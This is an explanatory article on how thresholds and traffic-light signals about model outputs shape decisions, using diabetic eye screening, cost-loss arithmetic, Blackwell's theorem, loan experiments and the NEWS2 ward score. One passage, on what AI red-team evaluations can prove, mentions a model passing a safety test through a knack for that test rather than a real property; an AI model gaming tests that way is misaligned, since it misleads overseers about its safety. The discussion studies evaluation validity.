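# Go/no-go signals for AI reliability: what thresholds and traffic lights do to decisions by commanders, clinicians and executives

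## What a go/no-go signal about an AI system is

A go/no-go signal is a message with two possible values, one meaning proceed and the other meaning stop or check. A traffic light has three or so ordered colours, each covering a range of probabilities or scores. Hospitals, weather services, armed forces and companies use both to show a computer model's estimate, or a verdict on the model itself, to people who have to act on it and have little time to study the underlying numbers.

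### An eye test in a family doctor's office

A patient with diabetes comes to a family doctor in the United States for a check-up. A staff member whose only training in eye photography is a four-hour course takes two pictures of each retina (the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye) and sends them to a server, which returns a result within seconds. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018), the result is either that the device has detected more than mild diabetic retinopathy and the doctor should refer the patient to an eye specialist, or that it has not and the patient should have another test in a year. The doctor, who may know little about retinas, has to decide what to do before the patient leaves.

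The device, IDx-DR, looks for diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. In 2018 it became the first AI system in any field of medicine that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to give a diagnosis without a clinician also reading the image.

The doctor makes only one of the several decisions behind the message on the screen. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes how the developers of IDx-DR trained separate detectors for the small bulges, bleeds and fatty deposits that mark the disease, and a further algorithm that combines the detectors' outputs into one result for the patient. Developers of many medical models also convert the model's score into an estimated probability, by comparing past scores with what happened to past patients, but users of IDx-DR never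 see a probability. IDx-DR's developers also set the signal threshold, which is the score at which "not detected" becomes "detected". An outside contractor locked the software before the trial began so that the company could not adjust it as results came in.

The message then ties each side of the threshold to an action, which the regulator helped determine. The FDA's decision summary, republished by the firm Innolitics, specifies immediate referral after a positive result, and a retest or referral when the device gives no result. Finally, the doctor may or may not refer the patient, who may or may not keep the appointment.

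In general terms, test data or a model's score gives an estimated probability, a signal threshold determines which colour that probability gets, and the colour leads to an action. The user also has an action threshold, whether or not anyone has written it down. This is the probability of harm above which the user does better to act, given how bad each kind of mistake would be. The designer's signal threshold may be quite different from the user's action threshold.

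### A risk in the world, one output, a whole system

The same eye test contains signals about three different things. "Retinopathy detected" describes a risk in the world, the state of a patient's eye. Before the diagnostic algorithm runs, a separate algorithm checks whether the pictures are good enough. Its "insufficient quality" message is an output-level signal about whether anyone can rely on the AI for this one patient. The FDA's authorisation is a system-level signal to clinics that the device as a whole is fit for a stated use. It followed a trial in which the pass marks were catching 85% of diseased patients and clearing 82.5% of healthy ones.

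Mistaking "insufficient quality" for "nothing found" can hurt patients. In the trial, 33 of 852 patients got "insufficient quality" as their final result, and Abràmoff and colleagues found that ten of the 33 had the disease. A doctor who made that mistake would have sent all ten home. Leaving such patients out of the analysis can also make the device look more accurate. In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, published in January 2026, every sensitivity and specificity figure fell once the researchers counted patients whose pictures the device could not analyse.

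Most field evidence on simple signals comes from medicine and weather warning, where the signals are about risks in the world, such as a patient deteriorating or a tornado striking. These fields have many cases, and the outcome is usually known within hours or days, so forecasters can check their probabilities and users can learn how much to trust a red warning. It is less clear how far the findings apply to signals about AI itself.

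An output-level signal needs a score that separates the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, and the user needs something better to fall back on when the light turns red. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. People can follow the AI more often without getting better at this. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), two ways of making an AI's advice more transparent both led people to follow it more. That helped because the AI was right more often than the average participant, but with better participants the same shift could have lowered accuracy. Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023), in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, found that people decided better when they saw the AI's uncertainty as well as its prediction. But the researchers used the known correct answers to check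 the uncertainty estimates before showing them to anyone, which a working system cannot do for a new case.

System-level signals require more evidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives three conditions for a safety test to support a claim about an AI model in use. The test must be large enough to reveal the failure rate that matters, its inputs must resemble the ones the model will meet, and a pass must reflect a real property of the model rather than a knack for passing that test. The size requirement alone is hard to meet when failures are rare. If a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 100, a test of 299 prompts keeps the chance of wrongly passing it below 5%. Suppose instead that the rate is either one in 1,000 or one in 2,000, and an executive thinks the two equally likely. After 520 prompts without a harmful answer, the executive should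 still assign a probability of about 44% to the higher rate. A green light based on that result would say very little about harms this rare.

There is also some doubt about what such lights measure. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers of the most advanced models base their thresholds on what a model can do, as a proxy for how likely and how severe the harm would be.

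### The statistics behind the light, in 1,000 cases

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients and a model that raises an alert for those it predicts will deteriorate. The base rate is the share of all patients who will deteriorate. Sensitivity is the share of those patients for whom the model raises an alert, and specificity is the share of the other patients for whom it raises none. A doctor looking at an alert wants to know the positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are for patients who will deteriorate. The table keeps sensitivity at 80% and specificity at 90% and changes only the base rate.

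| Out of 1,000 patients | Base rate 10% | Base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Will deteriorate | 100 | 10 |
| – alert (correct) | 80 | 8 |
| – no alert (missed) | 20 | 2 |
| Will not deteriorate | 900 | 990 |
| – no alert (correct) | 810 | 891 |
| – alert (false alarm) | 90 | 99 |
| All alerts | 170 | 107 |
| Positive predictive value | 80 of 170, about 47% | 8 of 107, about 7.5% |

The model is equally good in both columns, but nearly half of its alerts are right at a base rate of 10%, and only about one in thirteen is right at 1%. At the lower rate, healthy patients so outnumber sick ones that even a small share of mistakes among them produces far more false alarms than correct alerts. Staff who get that many false alarms may start to ignore the alerts, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect and hospitals often call alert fatigue.

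IDx-DR shows the same thing with real patients. About 24% of the patients in the American trial had more than mild retinopathy, and about 73% of positive results were right. *Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice* (Riotto, Gasser and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 1,141 patients at an eye hospital in Lausanne, who had joined its screening programme only after a full examination found no retinopathy. The device graded 102 of them as having moderate or severe disease, and retinal specialists agreed that four of those had at least moderate disease. Those counts give a specificity of about 91%, slightly better than in the trial, and a positive predictive value of about 4%. The two studies used different methods to determine who had disease, so the comparison is imperfect, but the trial's sensitivity and specificity would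 give a positive predictive value of about 3% at Lausanne's base rate.

The device's errors also burdened patients. It had overstated the disease in 285 people, and 266 of them had an angiogram, an imaging test that uses injected dye, to confirm the doctors' reading. But the specialists found no retinopathy in any of the 795 patients whom the device had cleared. *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, a Danish study from June 2026, also found that false positives were common. The researchers knew of no accepted standard for how accurate AI eye screening must be, and thought that the required accuracy depends on the setting and on how common the disease is.

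Two further measures, calibration and discrimination, apply to the probabilities themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk should turn out to have the disease. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients who have the disease above those who don't. Researchers often measure it by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

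A model can be good at ranking patients by risk (discrimination) and still turn the light red or green at the wrong point. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, use the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. It scored 0.91 for discrimination in 894 women. If someone divided all its probabilities by 100, the ranking and therefore the score would stay the same, but even a woman at extremely high risk would fall below any sensible threshold for advanced surgery.

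Finally, the probability itself can be uncertain, for instance because the developers had few cases to learn from. This second-order uncertainty can change a decision. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a man who would choose a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 5% or more. The fitted model gives him 5.1%. When the researchers rebuilt the model many times on resampled data and averaged the results, his risk was 4.7%, which changed the advice to no biopsy. Cases this close to the threshold are presumably a minority, but a man who sees only a red or green light cannot tell whether he is one of them.

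People seem able to use this kind of information. In *Uncertain About Uncertainty*, Padilla, Powell and colleagues (2021) showed volunteers a forecast of overnight temperatures as a spread of possible values, along with the forecaster's confidence in it. The volunteers made more cautious choices when the spread was wide, and also when the forecaster was less sure.

### Arguments for and against simple signals

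The arguments on both sides are largely empirical claims, and they may hold in one setting and fail in another.

Speed is probably the most widely accepted advantage of go/no-go signals. In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) criticize most medical thresholds but accept that risk groups tied to a recommended treatment make decisions easier in emergency care, where nobody has time to deliberate. Simple signals may also give people a shared language, since a nurse and a surgeon can agree beforehand what red means and who comes when it appears.

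Supporters also point to accountability, since others can inspect and dispute a pass mark that is fixed in advance. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a pass/fail test for AI systems that cannot begin until someone other than the developer has stated what failure rate society accepts. The figure and the reasons for it then go into a record that regulators can audit. Accountability depends on publication, though, so a company that picks its threshold privately gets only the simplicity.

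Probabilities are also hard to use for people who are poor with numbers, including many professionals. Padilla and colleagues recount a study in which 79% of gynaecologists wrongly answered a question about a patient's chance of breast cancer after a positive mammogram, the same kind of problem as in the table above. After training in how to restate the percentages as counts of women, 87% answered correctly, so showing the numbers more clearly may reduce this difficulty without a traffic light.

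Critics' first objection is that thresholds hide value judgements. Surgeons can use ADNEX to choose between conservative and advanced surgery, often with a threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians from different countries considered thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable, which means accepting up to 19 unnecessary operations per necessary one at the low end and up to one and a half at the high end. Building in any single threshold settles that disagreement without the patient being told. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, a guide for researchers, advises choosing thresholds beforehand with clinical experts and patient groups, and describes a single threshold as unlikely to suit everybody. Thresholds seem to be chosen more loosely in practice. *Regret in Treatment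 Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) found that people choosing thresholds have mostly ignored a method, available since 1975, for deriving them from what patients value, and that the common 50% cut-off in machine learning is a convention with no clear principle behind it.

A second objection is that coarsening, which replaces a fine scale with a few categories, loses detail by treating everyone within a category alike. The third is that it can give false certainty. Riley and colleagues built two models of the risk of dying within 30 days of a heart attack, one from 40,830 patients and one from 500. The small model gave one patient a risk of 24%, with a plausible range from about 8% to 58%. A light set to turn red at 10% would be red for that patient whether the range was that wide or only a few points across. But the range is hard to explain and may make patients anxious,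 so Riley and colleagues do not recommend that doctors show it to every patient by default.

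## What a threshold keeps and what it discards

How much a user loses through coarsening depends on the decision they have to make. Meteorologists work this out with the cost-loss model, a simple method from the early twentieth century that they use to compare yes/no forecasts with probabilities. The model applies just as well to an AI whose outputs sometimes need checking.

### The cost-loss rule

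Suppose that checking a case costs C and prevents the harm, that an uncaught failure costs L, and that the probability of failure is q. Letting such cases through without checking costs an average of q times L per case. Checking therefore costs less on average when C is less than q times L, which is the same as q being greater than C/L. The ratio C/L is the user's action threshold.

Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* derives the rule this way for users of forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), where q is a risk in the world, such as ice on a road. It also collects the few ratios that researchers have estimated for real users: 0.125 for gritting roads in winter, between 0.01 and 0.12 for deciding how much fuel an aircraft should carry, 0.03 for drying raisins, and, in an estimate by the meteorologist Allan Murphy, between 0.02 and 0.05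 for orchard owners. All of these people should act when the bad outcome is still quite unlikely, so a warning that appears only when it is more likely than not would come too late for all of them.

The rule still works when some of its assumptions are relaxed. If a check prevents only part of the loss, L is the part it can prevent. With C at 1 and L at 5, the threshold is 20%, but it rises to 25% if checks catch only 80% of failures. Users don't have to put a monetary value on every outcome, as long as they can say which outcomes they prefer and how strongly. Richardson adds that people who dislike risk, probably the majority in his view, will want to act at lower probabilities than they would based on costs alone. A designer who knows what a failure costs a customer may therefore not know the customer's threshold.

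### Two users and one light

Suppose an AI handles 1,000 cases and gives each a calibrated probability that its own output is wrong. The probability is 2% for 600 cases, 10% for 300 and 40% for 100. The expected numbers of failures are 12, 30 and 40, or 82 in all. Each user loses 1 by checking a case. User A loses 5 from each failure that gets through and so has an action threshold of 20%. User B loses 20 and so has a threshold of 5%. The designer gives both users the same output-level signal, a light that turns red above 20% and is otherwise green.

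Without any information about individual cases, A faces an average failure probability of 8.2%, which is below 20%, and lets every case through at an expected cost of 82 times 5, or 410. With the light, A checks the 100 red cases at a cost of 100 and lets the 900 green ones through. The green cases contain 42 failures, which cost 210, so the total is 310. If A saw the full probabilities, the same 100 cases would be the only ones above 20% and the total would still be 310, so the light saves A as much as the full probabilities would.

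B does much worse. Without information, B checks everything, because 8.2% is above 5%, and pays 1,000. With the light, B lets the green cases through, because 42 of the 900 fail, and that rate of 4.7% is just under B's threshold. B then pays 100 for checks and 840 for failures, 940 in total. With the full probabilities, B would also check the 300 cases at 10%, spending 300 more to avoid 30 failures that would cost 600, for a total of 640. The probabilities save B 360 and the light saves 60, one sixth as much.

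B is right to let green cases through, given that B knows only that they are green. A third of them carry twice the risk B would accept, but B has no way to tell which ones.

A third colour solves the problem. If yellow covers the range from 5% to 20%, A can check only red cases while B checks both yellow and red, and each has the same costs as with the full probabilities. Lowering the single threshold to 5% does not solve it, because the red cases would then include both the 10% and 40% groups and would fail 17.5% of the time on average, which is below A's 20% cutoff for checking. A would do best to ignore the light, at a cost of 410. Checking every red case would cost A 460, more than having no light.

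| What the user sees | Cost to A | Cost to B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 410 | 1,000 |
| Light, red above 20% | 310 | 940 |
| Light, red above 5% | 410 | 640 |
| Three colours, changing at 5% and 20% | 310 | 640 |
| Full probabilities | 310 | 640 |

A designer who can set only one threshold has to choose which user loses out. The 5% light has the lower combined cost for the two users (1,050 against 1,250), but A would lose the whole benefit. The 20% light would also be useless to some users. Someone with the raisin growers' ratio of 0.03 would find a 4.7% risk in green cases too high and would check all 1,000 cases anyway.

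Real forecasts show the same pattern. Richardson studied ECMWF's five-day forecasts of more than a millimetre of rain in a day, for the northern hemisphere outside the tropics in the winter of 2001–02, and measured how much of the saving from perfect foresight each kind of user would have got. From a single yes/no forecast, users with a ratio near 0.3 got up to 40% of it, and users below 0.2 or above 0.6 got nothing. He then produced probabilities from an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. When each user applied their own threshold to these probabilities, everyone gained more and a much wider range of users gained something. Some of that improvement must come from the ensemble containing more information than one forecast. But when Richardson fixed the ensemble's threshold at 20%, 50% or 80%, each choice again suited only some users.

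ECMWF's *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts* measures such savings on a scale from 0, where a forecast is no better than knowing the climate, to 1, where it gives perfect knowledge of the future weather. On the same kind of scale, the light scores about 0.30 for A and 0.07 for B, and the full probabilities would score about 0.39 for B. A loses nothing by seeing the light instead of the full probabilities, but 0.30 is still far below the score for knowing which outputs are wrong.

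A colour's meaning also changes with the mix of cases. Suppose that next month 300 of the safest cases are harder, so that 300 cases have a 2% risk and 600 have a 10% risk. The light still turns red for the same 100 cases, but green cases now fail 7.3% of the time, so B should check all the green ones too. If B saw the probabilities, B could keep checking every case above 5%, but with only the light, B has to notice the change from the failures.

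### Evidence that the user already has

So far A has known only what the AI provides about a case. Now suppose A sometimes notices something the AI had no access to, such as a customer's remark on the phone, and that this kind of evidence appears three times as often when the AI's output is wrong as when it is right. Such evidence triples the odds of failure (the chance that a case fails divided by the chance that it doesn't).

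In the 10% group, a case has odds of failure of 1 to 9. The evidence triples them to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. A should check the case, because letting it through has an expected loss of 1.25 and checking has a loss of 1. But A has only the green light. Among green cases, 42 fail for every 858 that don't. Tripling those odds gives 126 to 858, a probability of about 13%, so A lets the case through, which is the wrong decision for this case even though A's arithmetic is correct.

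A can also make the opposite error. If the evidence multiplied the odds by eight, A would put every such green case at 28% and check it. For a case from the 2% group, the true figure would be only 14%, and the check would be unnecessary. So the light, which did A no harm earlier, can now lead to both missed checks and unnecessary ones. Tripling the odds, for example, lowers the threshold that A needs to apply to the AI's own number from 20% to 7.7%. The threshold that a user with private evidence needs therefore changes from case to case, while the light's threshold stays fixed.

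All of this assumes that the evidence is new. If the AI had already taken the customer's remark into account, A would be counting it twice. People seem to make this mistake. In an experiment that Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues report in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, professional radiologists treated their own information and the AI's predictions as independent when they were not. The radiologists also gave the AI too little weight. Full probabilities allow a user to combine evidence well but don't guarantee it.

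### Blackwell's theorem

In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell worked out how far results like these generalise. His theorem concerns garbling. One signal is a garbling of another if someone could produce it from the other, by merging messages or adding random noise, without looking at the case again. A traffic light garbles a probability by merging many values into each colour, so nobody can recover the probability from the colour.

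Under the theorem, garbling a signal can leave expected utility unchanged or lower it, but cannot raise it (*Multi-agent decision making*, 2026). This is true for anyone who reasons correctly about probabilities, whatever their costs and prior beliefs. The converse also holds. If everyone who reasons correctly would do at least as well with one signal as with another, the second is a garbling of the first. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists a third equivalent condition, which explains why the result is true: every strategy possible with the garbled signal is also possible with the original. B, who has the full probabilities, could always convert them into red and green and then behave exactly as before.

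Nobody can reconstruct the 5% light from the 20% light, or the 20% light from the 5% one, so the reverse direction of the theorem implies that each is better for some users, such as A and B. Neither light is more informative for everyone, so choosing between them means deciding whose losses should count. Both are garblings of the three-colour version, which is at least as good as either for every user. The lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) warn that garbling is a strong condition and that most pairs of signals cannot be ranked.

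"At least as good" includes "equally good", and when two signals are equally good for a decision, using the simpler one does no harm. In an exercise from the same notes, two possibilities are equally likely, and a reading points to the right one three times in four. Someone who earns a prize for guessing correctly follows the reading and wins 75% of the time. A second, independent reading doesn't improve those odds. If it agrees with the first, the guess stays the same, and if it disagrees, the chances are even and any guess will do. But two readings that agree raise the probability to 90%, so the second reading would matter to someone who needed to be 85% sure before operating on a patient. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) makes the general point that the amount of information a signal preserves matters less than how much of it bears on the decision at hand. A loses nothing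 from the 20% light because A would act the same way at 2% as at 10%.

The theorem shows that a coarser signal cannot be better than a finer one for people who use both correctly. It is not by itself a reason to reject traffic lights, because it does not show how much is lost. That loss has to be calculated or measured, as researchers have done by rounding off real geopolitical forecasts.

### When a recommendation loses nothing

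Blackwell compares signals across all possible users. If the designer has a single user in mind and knows that user's losses from each outcome, a bare recommendation can do as well as any probability. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, prove this by substitution. They take any signal, however detailed, and replace each message with the action it would have led the user to take. A probability of 2% becomes "let it through", and so does a probability of 10% if the user is A. The user has good reason to follow the recommendation, because the action was the best response to each message it replaces and so is still the best response when the user can't tell which of them was sent. The user then acts as before in every case, with the same losses. The 20% light is this recommendation for A.

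Kamenica and Gentzkow developed the result for senders who want to influence the receiver, such as a prosecutor who chooses what to investigate before addressing a judge. Their proof compares a recommendation with the signal it replaces, and a sender with its own aims may have strategic reasons to make that original signal vague.

The result also requires that the user have no private information. *The Recommendation Principle in Information Design* (Murra-Anton, Rubbini and Serrano, 2025) gives the exact conditions under which recommendations suffice. One condition is that an action that is best at two different sets of beliefs is also best at anything in between, and everyone who follows the cost-loss rule satisfies it. But when users differ in ways the designer cannot see, a message has to be a plan with one action for each type of user. For A and B, three plans are worth sending, and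 they correspond to the colours of the three-colour light: both let the case through (green), only B checks (yellow), or both check (red).

Each additional user with a different threshold can require one more colour, so ten users with different thresholds could need eleven. Private evidence increases the number further because it changes a user's threshold from one case to the next. If users hold many kinds of evidence of varying strength, the signal needs so many colours that the designer might as well show the probability.

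### People who misuse the numbers

Blackwell's theorem assumes that people reason correctly about probabilities, but they often don't. Someone who misreads the finer signal may well do better with the coarser one.

*Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) explains how discarding detail can improve decisions. Suppose an AI gives a borrower a 55% chance of repaying, and approving the loan is the better choice whenever that chance is above 50%. A loan officer who is too sceptical of the AI may reject this application but approve one with a score of 80%. If the officer learns only that each score is above 50%, the two applications look alike. Applications above 50% are convincing enough as a group, so the officer approves both. Merging cases people misjudge with cases they judge correctly brings their decisions closer to those of a perfect reasoner.

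In one experiment, 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors read simplified versions of real applications and earned ten cents for each correct decision. Some saw no AI output, some saw the AI's probability, and the others saw only whether that probability was above a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%. The group with the 50% threshold was more accurate than every other group. They were 4 percentage points more accurate than the people who saw the probability, which closed about 40% of the gap between those people and perfect reasoning, and they decided about 7% faster.

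This is good evidence that a yes/no signal can beat a number in practice, but the setting suited the signal. Right and wrong decisions had the same value for both kinds of loan, so the designers knew everyone's action threshold and could set the signal threshold to match. The participants also knew nothing useful that the AI didn't. Under these conditions, a recommendation can help people who misread numbers without discarding anything of value. Even here, one threshold may not have been ideal for everyone. From each person's past decisions, Dreyfuss and Hoong estimated that about 45% of the specialists would do better with a different threshold, for an average gain of 2.5 points, though this is a model's prediction and not an experimental result.

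When people do have something to add, the advantage seems to disappear. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked about 1,500 people to judge whether statements were true, using an AI's calibrated probability and whatever they could find online. Participants underused the AI. When its probability was below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often if they had simply followed it. Full disclosure was still the best way to inform them. The researchers predicted an accuracy of 73.5% with the full probabilities, 73.2% with a three-level "stoplight" and 67.3% with no AI, and in a second experiment the stoplight and the full probabilities were statistically indistinguishable. The stoplight showed participants the average probability of the level (24%, 57% or 81%) instead of a colour, so the experiment measured the effect of losing detail, not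 of replacing a number with a word or a coloured light.

It seems that human error can make a light more useful than a probability, but doesn't make up for a badly placed threshold. In the loan experiment, the 30% and 70% lights were as simple as the 50% light but did not work as well.

### The number of tests behind a pass

A pass mark for a whole AI system is also a threshold, and a pass doesn't show how much the system was tested. Two suppliers could each report that their system had no failures in a safety test, even if one ran 50 trials and the other 1,000.

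If a system's true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p) to the power n. After a run with no failures, the usual 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, because any higher rate would make such a run even less likely. The bound is 5.8% for 50 trials and 0.3% for 1,000. Dividing three by the number of trials gives nearly the same answers. A system with a 2% failure rate has more than a one-in-three chance of completing 50 trials without a failure, but almost no chance of completing 1,000.

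Whether a buyer should care depends on the buyer's costs. A buyer who starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely should expect a rate of about 1.9% after 50 clean trials and about 0.1% after 1,000. Both rates are below A's and B's thresholds, so they would let the outputs of either system through. But if a failure costs as much as 200 checks, the action threshold is 0.5%. Although both systems are marked "pass", a buyer with those costs should check every output of the system with 50 trials and none from the system with 1,000.

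Assuming at the start that all failure rates are equally likely is too pessimistic for most products. A different assumption would change the estimate a lot after 50 trials but only a little after 1,000. The number of trials therefore determines how much a buyer is relying on the tests rather than on a prior opinion of the supplier, and it helps the buyer decide whether more testing would be worth the money. A supplier could prevent most of this confusion by printing the number of trials next to the result.

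### When one threshold is enough

The same light can serve users who weigh failures against checks differently. In the example, the 20% light suits anyone whose action threshold lies between 10% and 40%, meaning that a failure is between 2.5 and 10 times as bad for them as a check. All of them would check the 100 riskiest cases and no others. The range is this wide because the AI gives only three probabilities. If its scores were spread evenly along the scale, almost any difference between the signal threshold and the action threshold would lead to some wrong decisions, though a small difference would affect only cases where the choice hardly matters.

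The user must also have only two possible actions. Suppose A can take a quick look at a case, which costs 0.2 and catches half of all failures. A should now do nothing when the chance of failure is below 8%, take the quick look between 8% and 32%, and carry out a full check above that. A therefore needs three colours, even though the cost of a failure hasn't changed. A shortage of staff can reduce the number of colours needed. If B could check only 100 cases in every 1,000, B should check the 100 red ones, and the yellow light would be of no use.

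The user must also have no private evidence strong enough to change the decision, and somebody must keep the light accurate. Richardson notes that forecasters can generally correct unreliable probabilities by relabelling them. If cases marked 10% fail 25% of the time, a user who sees the numbers can start reading 10% as 25%. A user who sees only the light would find that green cases fail more often than they used to, nearly 10% of the time, but wouldn't know which ones to check, so only the designer could repair the light.

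The eye test in the family doctor's office comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, since the doctor has two options and little independent evidence about the retina. But a doctor who knows that a patient tends to miss appointments might reasonably want to refer that patient at a lower probability. The model for ovarian tumours is much further from meeting them, since clinicians disagree about its threshold so widely that the range includes both A and B.

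## The National Early Warning Score: one number and two thresholds on hospital wards

Nurses in England turn the vital signs of almost every adult hospital patient into a single number, the National Early Warning Score. The Royal College of Physicians, a British professional body for doctors, launched the score in 2012 and issued the current version, NEWS2, in December 2017. Of 140 acute hospital trusts, 139 had moved to NEWS2 or were doing so, according to *National Early Warning Score systems that alert to deteriorating adult patients* (2020), a briefing from NICE, the institute that advises the English health service.

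The score signals a risk in the world, namely that a patient is getting worse. It involves no AI, and a nurse can add it up on paper, but researchers compare newer models that do the same job against it. Each level has a fixed response, so the people who set the score's signal thresholds were in effect choosing an action threshold for every ward in the country.

### From vital signs to a response

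A nurse takes six measurements and scores each from 0 to 3, depending on how far it is from the normal range. Patients who need extra oxygen get 2 more points, so the highest possible total is 20. The Royal College of Physicians' *Chart 1* (2017) sets the points as follows.

| Measurement | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or fewer; 25 or more |
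| Oxygen saturation | 96% or more | 94–95% | 92–93% | 91% or less |
| Extra oxygen | No | – | Yes | – |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or less; 220 or more |
| Pulse per minute | 51–90 | 41–50; 91–110 | 111–130 | 40 or fewer; 131 or more |
| Consciousness | Alert | – | – | Newly confused or not fully alert |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0; 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | 35.0 or less |

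The table leaves out a second oxygen scale for patients with a type of respiratory failure in which too much oxygen can be harmful.

The total determines how often nurses repeat the measurements and who assesses the patient. Under the Royal College of Physicians' *Chart 4* (2017), nurses check a patient with a total of 0 at least every 12 hours. At 1 to 4, they check every four to six hours, and a registered nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to call for help. If any single measurement scores 3, nurses check hourly and the patient's doctors carry out a review. At 5 or 6, the nurse must tell the medical team immediately and request an urgent assessment by someone trained to treat acute illness. At 7 or more, the patient needs continuous monitoring and an emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills, which considers moving the patient to a high-dependency or intensive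 care unit.

The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) describes how a working party set the points by adjusting those in existing scores, partly on clinical opinion. An analysis of 198,755 sets of observations from about 35,000 admissions then found that the score was better than 33 others at identifying patients who, within 24 hours, would have a cardiac arrest, go to intensive care unexpectedly or die. The working party chose the thresholds by weighing how often each would trigger an alert against how well it predicted harm, because too many alerts would have overwhelmed hospitals and too few would have missed deteriorating patients.

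Workload also explains why a score of 3 on a single measurement now counts for less than a total of 5. The two counted equally in the original version, but the College downgraded the single 3 after an analysis found that escalating care for each one would increase the workload by 40% and detect only 3% more bad outcomes.

### Two patients with a score of 5

Suppose a man on a hospital ward has a temperature of 38.5°C, a pulse of 100, a breathing rate of 22 a minute and an oxygen saturation of 95%. His blood pressure is normal and he is alert. He gets 1 point each for temperature, pulse and saturation, and 2 for breathing rate, for a total of 5. A woman on the same ward has a systolic blood pressure of 88 and a pulse of 118, and her other measurements are normal. She gets 3 points for blood pressure and 2 for pulse, which also makes 5.

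The man may well have a chest infection. The woman could be bleeding internally and may need a surgeon and a blood transfusion. Both totals lead to the same urgent assessment. The nurse at the bedside can see every measurement on the chart, but a doctor who hears only "a 5 on ward six" over the phone can't tell which patient to see first.

Converting each measurement to points also loses detail. A patient with a pulse of 110, a temperature of 39.0°C, 20 breaths a minute, an oxygen saturation of 94% and otherwise normal readings scores 3. If each of these four measurements worsens by the smallest step on the chart, to 111, 39.1°C, 21 and 93%, the score is 8, and staff should call the emergency team. Few patients will be on four boundaries at once, but a single extra breath per minute can add 2 points and take a patient from 3 to 5.

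A patient's total doesn't show whether they were at 8 this morning and are recovering, or were at 1 and are getting worse. It also ignores age, how much extra oxygen the patient needs, and what is normal for that person. *Modifications to the National Early Warning Score 2* (Riccalton, Threlfall and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 12 studies that tried to add such information. In 11 of them, the modified score predicted at least one outcome better than NEWS2. Adding trends or more detail about oxygen looked promising, but the results for age were mixed. In one study, adding age improved predictions of death in hospital but not of admission to intensive care. None of the 12 studies tested whether using a modified score changed patients' outcomes.

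### How many alerts a threshold creates

Responding to the alerts a threshold triggers takes staff time, which researchers measure as the number of alerts per 100 patients per day. Pankhurst, Sapey and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study*, calculated this for 100,362 consecutive admissions to the Queen Elizabeth Hospital in Birmingham. The hospital was recording NEWS2 but still sending alerts based on an older score, so the response that a high NEWS2 score would normally trigger had little effect on the outcomes they observed. They counted deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care within 24 hours. They excluded scores taken after a decision not to attempt resuscitation, since such patients would rarely go to intensive care.

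Staff measured each patient's vital signs about 4.5 times a day. Alerting on every total score of 5 or more would have produced 37.6 alerts per 100 patients per day. Limiting alerts to one per patient per day would have reduced this to 12.3. If each response takes an hour, a figure Pankhurst and colleagues took from a single Dutch study, the hospital would need the equivalent of 7.8 full-time clinicians per 100 patients without the limit, or 2.6 with it.

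Alerts at a threshold of 5, based on the first score of each day, would have flagged 46% of the patients who died or went to intensive care in the next 24 hours. Clinicians would have had to assess 52 patients to find one of these. The positive predictive value was therefore about 2%, and the base rate was only 0.22%.

Lowering the threshold from 7 to 5 would triple the alerts, from 4.1 to 12.3 per 100 patients per day. The study's figures for first daily scores imply roughly 100 additional assessments for each additional event found. By the cost-loss rule, the lower threshold is worthwhile only if an assessment costs less than about a hundredth of what the hospital gains by catching an event in time. A hospital with spare doctors might accept the extra work. Pankhurst and colleagues worried that it would take doctors away from ward rounds and other ways staff find sick patients, and they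 did not support applying the threshold of 5 to every inpatient at their hospital.

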